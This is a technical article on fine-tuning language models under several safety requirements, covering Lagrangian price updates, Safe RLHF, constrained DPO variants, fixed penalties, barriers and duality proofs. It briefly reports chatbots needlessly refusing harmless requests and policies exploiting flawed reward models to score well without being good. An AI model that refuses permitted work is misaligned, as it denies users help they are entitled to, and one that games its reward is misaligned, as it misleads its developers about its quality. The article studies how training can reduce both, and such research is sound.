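# Constrained and multi-objective optimisation for fine-tuning language models with many safety objectives

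## The problem: one model, several safety requirements

Constrained optimisation and multi-objective optimisation are two ways to fine-tune a language model that has to meet several requirements. The constrained approach maximises one quantity, usually helpfulness, and sets a limit on each of the others. The multi-objective approach gives every quantity a weight and trains the model on the weighted total. Both use mathematics that is decades older than language models. Researchers applied it to alignment, the stage of training that gives a model the properties its developers want, because a single score for "a good response" has to cover too many different things.

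Suppose a company is preparing a general-purpose assistant that should be helpful. It should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but it should tell a programmer how to kill a stuck Unix process. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) mentions anecdotes of some chatbots refusing the programmer's request. The assistant should also keep private people's data private and refuse to help one user harass another.

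These aims conflict. An assistant that refuses every request gives no dangerous help and leaks nothing, but nobody would use it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the conflict with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is more helpful, while a refusal with a warning about the law is safer. The safety requirements also conflict with one another. Training a model to decline dangerous requests often makes it decline harmless ones that merely look risky (Han, 2026, *Safety as a Budget*).

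### How a model learns from scores

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, using a very large corpus. Any further training is called fine-tuning. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good responses to sample prompts. The resulting model is the reference model for the alignment stage. A language model can be treated as a policy π, a rule that gives each prompt x a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y. The reference model is written π_ref.

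Alignment needs a measure of which responses are better, and this usually comes from preference data. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to assign a number r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that annotators prefer y to y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards are each chosen 50% of the time, while a response whose reward is two points higher is chosen about 88% of the time.

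A cost model does the same job for something undesirable, so a higher score means a worse response. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, but a limit requires a point on the scale with a fixed meaning. Dai and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to label each response safe or unsafe, as well as to rank each pair separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. An extra term in the cost model's training loss pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below. "Safe" meant free of risk in all 14 of their categories of harm, so a single cost covered all 14. A company that wants separate limits for privacy and harassment has to build a cost for each.

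There are two common ways to train the policy on such judgements. In policy-gradient training, the model writes responses, a scorer rates them, and each update makes the well-rated ones more probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a version that samples several responses to the same prompt and rates each against the rest of its group; Han used groups of four. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither sampling nor a separate reward model. It trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. DPO is attractive partly because it uses less memory and computation. Safe RLHF, the policy-gradient method of Dai and colleagues, has to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*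 (2025) cites the memory and computation this requires as a drawback.

Reward models make mistakes, and a policy trained heavily on one will drift towards responses that score well without being good. Developers guard against this with a KL penalty, which measures how far the policy π has moved from the model it started as, π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over prompts x and the policy's own responses y. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy moves away from π_ref. A coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, so a large β keeps the policy close to π_ref.

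### Two ways to write the problem

Let r be the reward, let c₁, …, cₘ be m costs, and let b₁, …, bₘ be their limits. The symbol E stands for an average over prompts and over the policy's responses. The constrained problem is:

(a) maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[cᵢ(x, y)] ≤ bᵢ for every i = 1, …, m.

The multi-objective problem has weights w₀, …, wₘ, none of them negative, and no limits:

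(b) maximise w₀·E[r(x, y)] − w₁·E[c₁(x, y)] − … − wₘ·E[cₘ(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Turning several objectives into one number this way is called scalarisation. For the company's assistant, m is 4, covering dangerous help, needless refusals, leaks of private data and harassment. Each average can use its own set of prompts. Han trains a model that reads images as well as text, averaging harmful assistance over harmful requests and refusals over benign ones. The main experiment limits both averages to 10%. Because Han's costs are probabilities, their averages estimate rates, and an operator would also state the requirement as a rate.

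Published versions of problem (a) differ. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, replace costs that should be low with secondary scores that should be high, and require a given improvement over the reference model. Apart from the signs and the starting point, this is the same problem. Dhillon and colleagues make a larger change by using the ordinary supervised loss on the task as the objective. This merges two stages of training into one and, they argue, makes the KL penalty unnecessary.

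### Four imaginary models

To illustrate the terms, suppose the company has only four candidate models and two costs, each with a limit of 10%. The numbers are invented, and the KL penalty has already been subtracted from the helpfulness score.

| Model | Helpfulness | Dangerous help | Needless refusals | Feasible | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 18% | 3% | no | yes |
| B | 7.0 | 10% | 6% | yes | yes |
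| C | 6.0 | 4% | 8% | yes | yes |
| D | 5.5 | 6% | 9% | yes | no |

A model is feasible if it meets every limit. B, C and D are feasible, but A is not, because it gives dangerous help too often. A constraint is active at a model that meets its limit exactly, as B does for dangerous help. The other constraint, on refusals, is inactive at B because B is four percentage points within the limit.

A problem is strictly feasible when at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare, as C does here. The optimisation literature also calls this Slater's condition. The guarantees of Zhang and colleagues depend on it, as do those in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026).

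One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2019, *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*). C dominates D because it is more helpful, gives less dangerous help and refuses less. A model is Pareto-optimal if no available model dominates it, and the scores of all such models form the Pareto front. Pareto-optimality does not depend on limits, so A is on the front even though the company could never ship it, while D meets both limits but is not on the front.

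The answer to problem (a) is B, the most helpful of the feasible models. The answer to problem (b) depends on the weights. Suppose helpfulness has weight 1 and each percentage point of needless refusals subtracts 0.1 from the total. If each percentage point of dangerous help also subtracts 0.1, A scores highest, with 5.9 against 5.4 for B and 4.8 for C. If the penalty for dangerous help is 0.3 instead, C scores highest. The company gets B only if it sets this penalty between about 0.16 and 0.20, a range it could not have worked out from the 10% target alone.

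### Limits compared with weights

A limit lets a developer state a safety requirement directly. Once the average is under the limit, making the model safer no longer improves the training objective, and training can go back to improving helpfulness. Dhillon and colleagues consider this an advantage over a weighted sum, which would keep pushing a model that is already harmless enough. They also object that practitioners find weights by trial and error, checking after each attempt whether the model meets a minimum they had in mind from the start. Weights can also be implicit. Dhillon and colleagues cite earlier work in which one reward model was trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data in a three-to-one ratio, which fixes the trade-off between the two just as a coefficient in a formula would.

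The fullest case for limits comes from Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on deep learning in general. They argue that a coefficient sets a trade-off but doesn't control the level the model reaches on a requirement. Its meaning depends on the units of everything else in the sum, and a value that works for one model may fail for the next. In their example, at least half of a classifier's parameters had to be zero, and searching for the right coefficient by bisection took seven complete training runs to come within one percentage point of the target. That example had only one requirement, and training a language model takes far more compute. With several requirements, the developer has to find all the coefficients together, because changing one shifts the results on the others.

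Ramirez and colleagues also argue that explicit limits make companies more accountable. Anybody can see when a company raises a limit from 5% to 10%, but lowering a coefficient has the same effect and passes for routine tuning. A company that uses weights can also publish a target and adjust the weights until the model passes a test, but it is then solving problem (a) by hand, with a training run for each guess.

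There is also a good case for using weights. A weight specifies how much helpfulness the developer would give up to avoid one more harmful response, which a limit leaves out. In problem (a), a model that gives dangerous help 9.9% of the time is as acceptable as one that does so 0.1% of the time, while a model at 10.1% is unacceptable however useful it is. Few people think about harm that way. For a mild fault such as a curt tone, there may be no threshold worth defending. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a penalty then describes the problem better, as it does for any soft preference or rough proxy. A weighted sum also always identifies a best model among the candidates. Limits can conflict and rule out every candidate, as they would in the example above if both were set at 2%.

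Limits also depend more on accurate measurement than weighted sums do. If a scorer overstates every response's score by the same amount, the best policy under a weighted sum does not change, because every total shifts equally. The same error effectively shifts a limit by its full size. Han encountered this problem when using an open model as the scorer. On harmless requests, the scorer gave an average refusal probability of 0.18 where the labelled rate was 0.02, so the policy appeared to violate a 10% limit that it easily met, and training tried to reduce refusals that were already rare. A developer who states requirements as rates therefore has to check that the scorer's average matches the true rate.

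One problem can use both weights and limits. Li and colleagues combine the soft objectives in a weighted sum and set a limit on each hard one. That seems the natural way to treat the assistant's case, with limits for dangerous help and leaks of private data, and weights for brevity and tone. Anthropic draws a comparable line in the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, which reserves absolute rules for a few high-stakes behaviours and leaves the rest to judgement. These are rules of conduct, not terms in a training objective, but Anthropic gives the familiar reasons that bright lines are predictable and easy to test, and that they can work badly in situations nobody foresaw.

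### What remains to settle

Problems (a) and (b) are closely related. The usual way to solve (a) is the Lagrangian method, which replaces each limit with a penalty, the corresponding cost times a multiplier λᵢ, and adjusts the multipliers during training until the limits hold. When the multipliers are fixed, training the policy means solving problem (b) with w₀ = 1 and wᵢ = λᵢ. Zhang and colleagues ask whether this method can find the best constrained policy when the candidates are only those that a network's parameters can produce. The answer is not obvious, because that set is generally not convex, whereas the set of all possible policies is.

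A developer who prefers weights cannot, in general, reach every good trade-off by adjusting them. Lin and colleagues repeat a standard result that optimising a weighted sum finds only the convex part of a Pareto front and misses any stretch where the front bends inwards. How much this matters for language models depends on the shape of their fronts.

Finally, both problems use averages, which can hide where a model fails. A model that gives dangerous help in 10% of cases might fail occasionally on every kind of request, or every time on one kind. For this reason, *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) replaces average limits with limits that must hold on every example. Several requirements can also apply to the same response. A request for help writing to a former partner, and for that person's new address, involves helpfulness, privacy and harassment, and the model must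 satisfy all three requirements in one reply. How do the theory and the training change when several requirements apply to a single example?

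## How Lagrangian training adjusts a price for each requirement

The Lagrangian method gives each limit a multiplier λᵢ, or price, which sets how heavily training penalises the model for breaking that limit. Training raises λᵢ while the model breaks the limit and lowers it while the model has slack. The developer chooses the limits, and training determines the weights of problem (b).

### From limits to prices

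Write J(π) for the objective of problem (a), the average reward minus the KL penalty. With m constraints, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ₁(E[c₁] − b₁) − … − λₘ(E[cₘ] − bₘ), where every λᵢ ≥ 0.

A policy that exceeds limit i loses λᵢ for every unit of excess, and a policy below the limit gains λᵢ for every unit of slack. A feasible policy has no excess, so its value of L is at least J(π). The maximum of L over all policies, written g(λ), is therefore at least as high as the constrained optimum for any prices. The dual problem is to find the prices that minimise this upper bound. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the constrained optimum.

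The slope of g shows which way to move the prices. Let π_λ be the policy that maximises L at the current prices. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, show for one constraint that the slope of g is the limit minus the average cost of π_λ. A change in λ also changes π_λ, but π_λ already sits at a maximum of L, so a small shift in it makes almost no difference. A step that lowers g therefore moves each price in proportion to the violation:

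λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + α(E[cᵢ] − bᵢ)).

Here α is a step size. The clip at zero keeps the price from becoming negative, which would reward the model for breaking the limit. It also removes the penalty term for requirements that the model meets anyway. In the earlier example with four candidate models, the refusal limit is inactive at model B, so the price on refusals falls to zero. B then scores highest for any price on dangerous help between 0.125 and about 0.167 per percentage point.

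Finding π_λ exactly would take a complete training run for every change of price. Most implementations take small steps on both sides instead, which is why the method also goes by the name "primal-dual". For the company's assistant, with its four costs, one step goes as follows:

1. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model and the four cost models score each response.
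3. A policy-gradient update makes responses with a high r − λ₁c₁ − … − λ₄c₄ more probable, subject to the KL penalty. The limits play no part here, since subtracting a constant from every score does not change which policy is best.
4. For each cost, the training program averages the scores, subtracts the limit, multiplies by α and adds the result to λᵢ. Any negative price becomes zero.

Suppose α is 0.01 per percentage point and both limits are 10%. If the model gives dangerous help in 14% of cases, the price for dangerous help rises by 0.04. If it assists harassment in 7% of cases, the price for harassment falls by 0.03. The fourth step takes almost no computation because the scores already exist. The extra work in adding a requirement is building and running its scorer.

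### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues brought this loop to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF, which they describe as the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with training on human feedback. The method has one cost and therefore one multiplier. They first wrote the constraint as a limit on the cost of every possible response, but replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter version.

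The runs started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B trained on 52,000 examples of following instructions. The reward model and the cost model are also LLaMA-7B networks, and each outputs a single number. The policy learns through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. PPO uses the ratio of each token's probability after the update to its probability before. In these runs, moving that ratio more than 10% in the favoured direction does not improve the training objective any further.

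A large multiplier creates a practical problem, because it inflates the training signal and with it the size of the updates. Dai and colleagues therefore divide the signal by 1 + λ, which turns it into a weighted average:

(1/(1 + λ))·r − (λ/(1 + λ))·c.

At λ = 1 the reward and the cost count equally, and at λ = 9 the cost has 90% of the weight. The method also splits the KL penalty evenly between the reward and the cost, so the penalty's strength stays constant at β/2 after the division by 1 + λ. Relative to the reward, however, its strength is (1 + λ)β/2, as multiplying everything by 1 + λ again shows. Raising λ therefore also keeps the model closer to its reference, which problem (a) does not require.

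Their update of the multiplier differs from the textbook version as well. It changes the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(E[c] − b).

This keeps λ positive without clipping. The estimate of E[c] is a moving average of recent cost scores, which smooths out noise from single batches. The factor λ on the right slows the update when λ is small. With α = 0.04 and an average cost one unit over the limit, one update raises a λ of 1 by about 4%, but a λ of 0.1 by only 0.4%. If λ has fallen close to zero because costs stayed under the limit for a long time, it will be slow to recover.

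Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, crowdworkers labelled responses from the latest model, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models on the labels, then fine-tuned the policy with PPO. From the second round on, they also attacked the model and added the prompts that succeeded to the data. The limit on the average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. A cost below zero means "safe", so the lower limit required the average cost to be within the safe range by a margin.

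Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, against 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In pairwise comparisons by human evaluators, Beaver-v3 led by 364 Elo points in helpfulness and 238 in harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, evaluators would therefore prefer Beaver-v3 about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the leads were 245 and 268 points.

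We can't tell from the totals how much of this was due to the multiplier, because the three rounds also introduced new prompts, labels and scorers. A comparison within the first round is more informative. Dai and colleagues replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight on the cost, trying 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The extreme weights improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluation.

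This is good evidence that one adaptive run can replace a search over weights, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight could do as well. When the duality gap is zero, a fixed weight equal to the best multiplier has the same optimum, and that weight may lie between the grid points.

Labelling helpfulness and safety separately also helped. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% on a single overall preference. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its gain in harmlessness was much smaller than with Safe RLHF.

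### Why prices overshoot

A multiplier can overshoot even when the duality gap is zero. Let u be the percentage of dangerous requests that a model helps with, and let the limit be 10%. Suppose that helpfulness, after the KL penalty, equals −0.05(20 − u)². Without a limit, the best value of u is 20, and each further reduction lowers helpfulness by more than the one before. At u = 10, reducing u lowers helpfulness at a rate of one unit per percentage point, so the correct multiplier is λ = 1.

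Each training step moves u by 5 times the slope of the Lagrangian, which is 0.1(20 − u) − λ, and moves λ by 0.05 times the violation, u − 10. Both updates use the values of u and λ from before the step. The first two columns of results below follow this rule, and the other two show remedies.

| Step | u (%) | λ | u with a smaller multiplier step (0.01) | u with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
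| 0 | 20.0 | 0.00 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 1.00 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 1.56 | 17.9 | 10.6 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 1.42 | 16.2 | 10.2 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 1.00 | 14.8 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.76 | 13.6 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 11.8 | 0.82 | 12.7 | 10.0 |

At step 4 the model meets the limit exactly, but λ has reached 1.56 because it is a running total of all the earlier violations. This value is too high and pushes u down to 5.8%, where the loss of helpfulness is twice what the limit requires. λ starts to fall only when u is below 10%, and it then falls too far, so u exceeds the limit again after step 10. The swings shrink each cycle, and u eventually settles at 10%.

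The swings shrink only because the helpfulness curve bends. If helpfulness rose by a constant one unit per percentage point, the same step sizes would make the swings grow by about 12% a step. The KL penalty causes some of the bend, so a small β can make the oscillation worse. A moving average of the cost can also make it worse, because it delays the price's response to changes in the model.

The simplest remedy for the oscillation is to use a smaller step for the multiplier than for the model. With a multiplier step of 0.01 instead of 0.05, u falls steadily and never undershoots, but it stays above the limit for longer and is still at 12.7% after 12 steps.

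Averaging is another remedy. Each step changes λ by α times the violation, so over K steps the average violation is (λ at the end − λ at the start)/(αK). Clipping can only make the final λ larger, so with clipping the average violation is at most this amount. If λ stays bounded, this bound shrinks towards zero as K grows, however much the individual models swing. However, the result applies to a mixture of all K models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, for example, proves its guarantee for a model drawn at random from the K models of the run, so the guarantee does not apply if a company simply ships the last one.

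Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed a remedy from control engineering, the PID controller. It adds three terms: one proportional to the current error, one to the accumulated error (the integral) and one to the error's rate of change (the derivative). The ordinary multiplier has only the integral term. In the last column of the table, the price is λ plus 0.1 times the current violation. The added term makes the price high from the first step, when the violation is large, and disappears as u approaches the limit. The total price stays at exactly 1, and the violation halves at every step. This result depends on a coefficient chosen to suit the example. In real training there is no formula for choosing it, so PID control adds settings that someone has to tune.

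Optimistic updates also add a proportional term. Each step uses twice the current violation minus the previous one, which assumes that the latest trend will continue. The steps add up to the usual multiplier plus α times the current violation. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) built *ReLOAD*, a method for constrained reinforcement learning in general, on such updates and proved that its final policy converges. Li, Ju and Shroff use an optimistic method to pursue the same goal for language models.

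Multipliers can also guard against flaws in the reward itself. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues consider a reward that combines several reward models. Each model is a useful guide only up to a certain score, beyond which more optimisation makes the responses worse. The paper uses constraints to keep the policy from exceeding those scores, and the multipliers act as the reward models' weights, which change during training.

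### Adjusting the price with preference pairs

Safe RLHF needs PPO, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. Constrained DPO (C-DPO), the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps the multiplier λ but trains the policy with DPO instead. DPO learns from pairs of responses, so C-DPO uses the current λ to label each pair, scoring both responses with r − λc and marking the higher-scoring one as preferred.

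Suppose one response has reward 5 and cost 6, and another has reward 2 and cost −2. At λ = 0.2 the first scores higher, 3.8 to 2.4. At λ = 0.5 the second scores higher, 3 to 2. As λ changes, the preferred response in pairs like this one changes too, and the model trains on the new labels. In theory, the labels should be drawn at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. To save computation, Liu and colleagues always prefer the response with the higher score, which discards information about how close the two scores were.

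After each round of DPO, the model writes four responses to each of 1,000 prompts, a cost model scores them, and λ moves by 0.04 times the violation. At the end, the program returns the model with the highest reward among those that met the limit. Oscillation is therefore fairly harmless, because the program can return an earlier model if the final round goes badly. However, training takes a lot of compute because every change of λ requires another DPO run. Liu and colleagues kept the compute manageable by training small add-on matrices (LoRA) rather than all the weights of Llama-2-7B, on 15,000 pairs and a single 40 GB graphics processor.

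They set one constraint, an average cost of at most 0, and λ settled near 0.4. The test used 2,000 new prompts with five responses to each:

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

C-DPO at λ = 0.4 comes close to the limit and gives up less than a third of the reward that plain DPO reaches. Beaver-v1 is far below the limit and earns little reward, as it would if the price were too high. But the comparison is imperfect because Beaver-v1 started from a different base model, and the scorers used in the test also labelled C-DPO's training pairs.

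At λ = 0.4, the model met its constraint on the average cost, which was −0.58. But the individual costs had a standard deviation of 16.7, so a large share of the responses was probably on the unsafe side of zero.

C-DPO still needs a reward model and a cost model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* reduces the number of networks to train from three to two. Its method, PD-DPO, first runs ordinary DPO on the helpfulness pairs, which gives a purely helpful model π_r. DPO ties reward to probability, so π_r already contains the information that a reward model would supply. For the policy π that is optimal at price λ, the cost of a response then equals

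c(x, y) = (β/λ)·log(π_r(y|x)/π(y|x)),

up to a constant for each prompt. A harmful response is thus one that the final model makes much less probable than the helpful model does. PD-DPO inserts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains π on the harmlessness pairs, with no separate cost model.

Adjusting the Lagrange multiplier is harder because someone has to measure how harmful the current model is. In the theoretical version, people repeatedly judge whether its responses are safe. One part of the error in reward and constraint satisfaction then shrinks in proportion to 1/√K over K rounds. The other parts come from imperfect estimates of harm and from responses that the preference data cover badly. The proof assumes that any policy is available and leaves the limits of a real network to future work.

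Most of the experiments use a fixed λ of 1, 2, 3 or 4 instead of adjusting it. On a safety test set, the resulting models beat most of their open competitors but lost to Beaver-v3. Training these models took a single processor, compared with eight for Beaver-v3.

An adaptive version starts from the model with λ = 2 and uses a cost model from Safe RLHF. Its multiplier rose while the cost was over the limit and then fell, within 20 steps and less than an hour. The paper reports a large improvement, but its tables give reason to doubt this. At the limit used, 1.495, one table gives the adaptive model scores of −3.0 for harmlessness and −10.0 for helpfulness. Another gives the model with a fixed λ of 3 scores of 10.6 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness, on the same test set with the same scorers.

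The outcome was also very sensitive to the limit. Raising it from 1.4 to 1.6 moved helpfulness from −12.3 to 1.7. Developers who have to choose the limit to three decimal places by looking at the results are using it as a tuning coefficient.

### A fixed penalty or a barrier instead of a multiplier

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, want to abolish the adjustable multiplier. They argue that its updates make training unstable and that its guarantees hold only on average over the run, which is little use when nobody can average the weights of a large model. They also blame it for leaving models open to jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request as an innocent one. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

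E[r] − λ·max(0, E[c] − b)

with a fixed λ, along with the usual KL penalty. The penalty applies only above the limit, so unlike a weighted sum it gives no credit for extra safety.

They prove that if no reward exceeds R_max in size and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum. The bound on the violation holds because a policy that exceeded the limit by more than ε would score below R_max − λε, which is at most zero, while the constrained optimum incurs no penalty and scores at least zero. This assumes that the constrained optimum has a non-negative reward. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, λ must be twice as large for the argument to work.

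The penalty therefore has to be large enough. When the duality gap is zero, any λ above the optimal multiplier enforces the limit exactly, so the developer has to guess an upper bound on that multiplier instead of searching for its value. In the one-dimensional example, where the optimal multiplier is 1, a fixed penalty of 0.5 leaves u at 15%, while any penalty above 1 puts the optimum at 10%.

Guessing very high causes a different problem. With a penalty of 2 and the same step size as before, u ends up jumping between 6.7% and 13.3% forever, because the penalty is at full strength just above the limit and absent just below it. The model now oscillates instead of the price, and only smaller training steps will reduce the oscillation.

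The experiments of Pandit and colleagues are consistent with this. When λ varied between 3 and 10, nearly half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts improved enough to meet their safety threshold. With λ fixed at 30, every response met it, but many became much less helpful. If training had found the true optimum, a larger penalty should not have reduced helpfulness once the limit was met. The loss of helpfulness therefore suggests a problem in the optimisation, though an error in the cost scores could contribute. For practical use, Pandit and colleagues recommend choosing a moderate λ by experiment, an approach the theorem does not cover.

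Human judges compared responses to 1,172 prompts and preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF by 602 to 503 on helpfulness and by 677 to 455 on harmlessness, with the rest tied. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22, according to CS-RLHF's own cost model. However, CS-RLHF changes both the cost model and the penalty, and Pandit and colleagues leave separating the two effects to future work.

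The cost model may well be the more important change. Pandit and colleagues trained theirs as a plain classifier on 2,500 responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". It classified 786 of 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of these. The Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 of the same 1,000 as safe, apparently because it reacts to words such as "dangerous" even inside a refusal. A multiplier updated from these scores will keep rising even when the language model is mostly safe, and a PID controller cannot correct that.

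Their theoretical explanation for the errors is less convincing. They argue that when the Safe RLHF cost model is trained, comparisons between responses outnumber the safety labels and can push a safe response into the unsafe range. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published counts both responses' safety labels again with every comparison. With that correction, the safe response in the critics' worked example scores −0.45 and stays in the safe range. Dai and colleagues had also tried using a safety classifier to supply the cost and found it much less effective than their design. The two teams used different data, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

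A logarithmic barrier is a gentler alternative to a fixed penalty, and Dhillon and colleagues use one in L3Ms, their method for fine-tuning under constraints. For each requirement, the barrier adds μ·log(bᵢ − E[cᵢ]) to the objective, where μ is a small positive number. This term falls towards minus infinity as the average cost approaches its limit, so it pushes the model away from the limit before the constraint is violated. The slope of the barrier acts as a price of μ/(bᵢ − E[cᵢ]) on each requirement. Because this price is calculated from the requirement's own slack, it doesn't need a running total, which could overshoot.

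The barrier keeps the model slightly inside the limit, and a smaller μ lets it get closer. In the one-dimensional example, the best u is 9.1% for μ = 1 and 9.9% for μ = 0.1. Training usually starts with a larger μ and reduces it step by step, because a tiny μ makes the barrier rise almost vertically at the limit. Most reference models would start out violating the limit, where the barrier is undefined because it takes the logarithm of a negative number. The standard solution is to extend the curve as a straight line from a point just inside the limit. Beyond that point, the barrier is a penalty with a fixed slope, which again has to be steep enough to bring the model back.

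## When the duality gap vanishes

When the duality gap is zero, a developer who knew the best Lagrange multipliers in advance could train the model once on a weighted sum of the objectives, using the multipliers as fixed weights. Under a mild condition, the gap is zero when the policy can be any rule in distribution space, the set of all rules that assign probabilities to responses. A real network can produce only some of these rules, and this limitation, called the parametrisation gap, can make the duality gap nonzero.

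### A proof by mixing policies

Averaging the probabilities that two policies give each response produces another policy, so the space of distributions is convex. The rest of the proof follows in five steps.

1. Average scores are linear in the policy. If one policy gives dangerous help in 18% of cases and another in 4%, an equal mixture does so in 11%.
2. The KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's divergence from the reference model is at most the average of the two divergences. The objective J, which is the average reward minus the KL penalty, is therefore at least as high for the mixture as the average of the two separate values.
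3. For each policy, record its violations uᵢ = E[cᵢ] − bᵢ and its objective J. Add every point that is worse, with larger violations or a lower objective. By steps 1 and 2, the resulting set of points is convex.
4. Let p* be the constrained optimum. No policy that meets the limits scores above p*, so the point with zero violations and objective p* is on the edge of the set. A convex set has a flat supporting surface at every edge point. This means that there are numbers μ ≥ 0 and λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero, for which μJ − λ₁u₁ − … − λₘuₘ ≤ μp* holds for every policy.
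5. Suppose μ were zero. Then λ₁u₁ + … + λₘuₘ could never be negative. But a strictly feasible policy has a negative uᵢ for every limit, which makes the sum negative. So μ is positive, and dividing by it gives J − λ₁u₁ − … − λₘuₘ ≤ p* for every policy, with new prices λᵢ/μ.

The left side of the last inequality is the Lagrangian, so its maximum g(λ) is at most p*. Since g(λ) is never below p*, the two are equal and the gap is zero.

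Strict feasibility is the only condition a developer has to think about. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, consider it easy to satisfy, because a model that refuses anything risky is well within a safety limit. This argument works for a single limit, but the company in the earlier example also limits needless refusals, so it needs a policy that refuses dangerous requests and still answers harmless ones.

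### The optimal policy in closed form

The KL penalty also allows an explicit formula for the policy that maximises the Lagrangian. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave the formula for any number of constraints. The derivation below follows *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026).

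Fix the prices and define the net reward of a response as s(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ₁c₁(x, y) − … − λₘcₘ(x, y). The policy can treat each prompt separately, so it is enough to solve the problem for one prompt x. Define

Z(x) = the average of exp(s(x, y)/β) over responses y from the reference model, and

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(s(x, y)/β)/Z(x).

The second formula reweights the reference model, multiplying each response's probability by the exponential of its net reward over β. Dividing by Z(x), the normaliser, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives s = β·log(π_λ/π_ref) + β·log Z. Substituting this into the Lagrangian for prompt x shows that any policy π scores

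β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_λ. So π_λ is the unique maximiser, and its score is β·log Z(x). Averaging over prompts and adding back the limits gives the dual function:

g(λ) = β·E[log Z(x)] + λ₁b₁ + … + λₘbₘ.

The formula no longer contains a maximum over all policies. It is a function of m numbers, one for each requirement, and computing it requires only responses from the reference model and their scores.

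### A worked example

Suppose there is one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model makes them equally likely, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1. The developer limits the probability of A to 0.1, so A has a cost of 1 and the others have a cost of 0.

Without the limit, the weights are e² = 7.389, e = 2.718 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the fourth column.

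| Response | Reward | Reference model | No limit | A limited to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.100 |
| B | 1 | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.658 |
| C | 0 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.242 |

With the limit, the weight of A becomes exp(2 − λ). For A to have a probability of 0.1, this weight must be one ninth of the combined weight of B and C, 3.718, so exp(2 − λ) = 0.413 and λ = 2.884. The limit moves probability from A to the other two responses, but B remains 2.718 times as likely as C because λ does not affect the weight of either.

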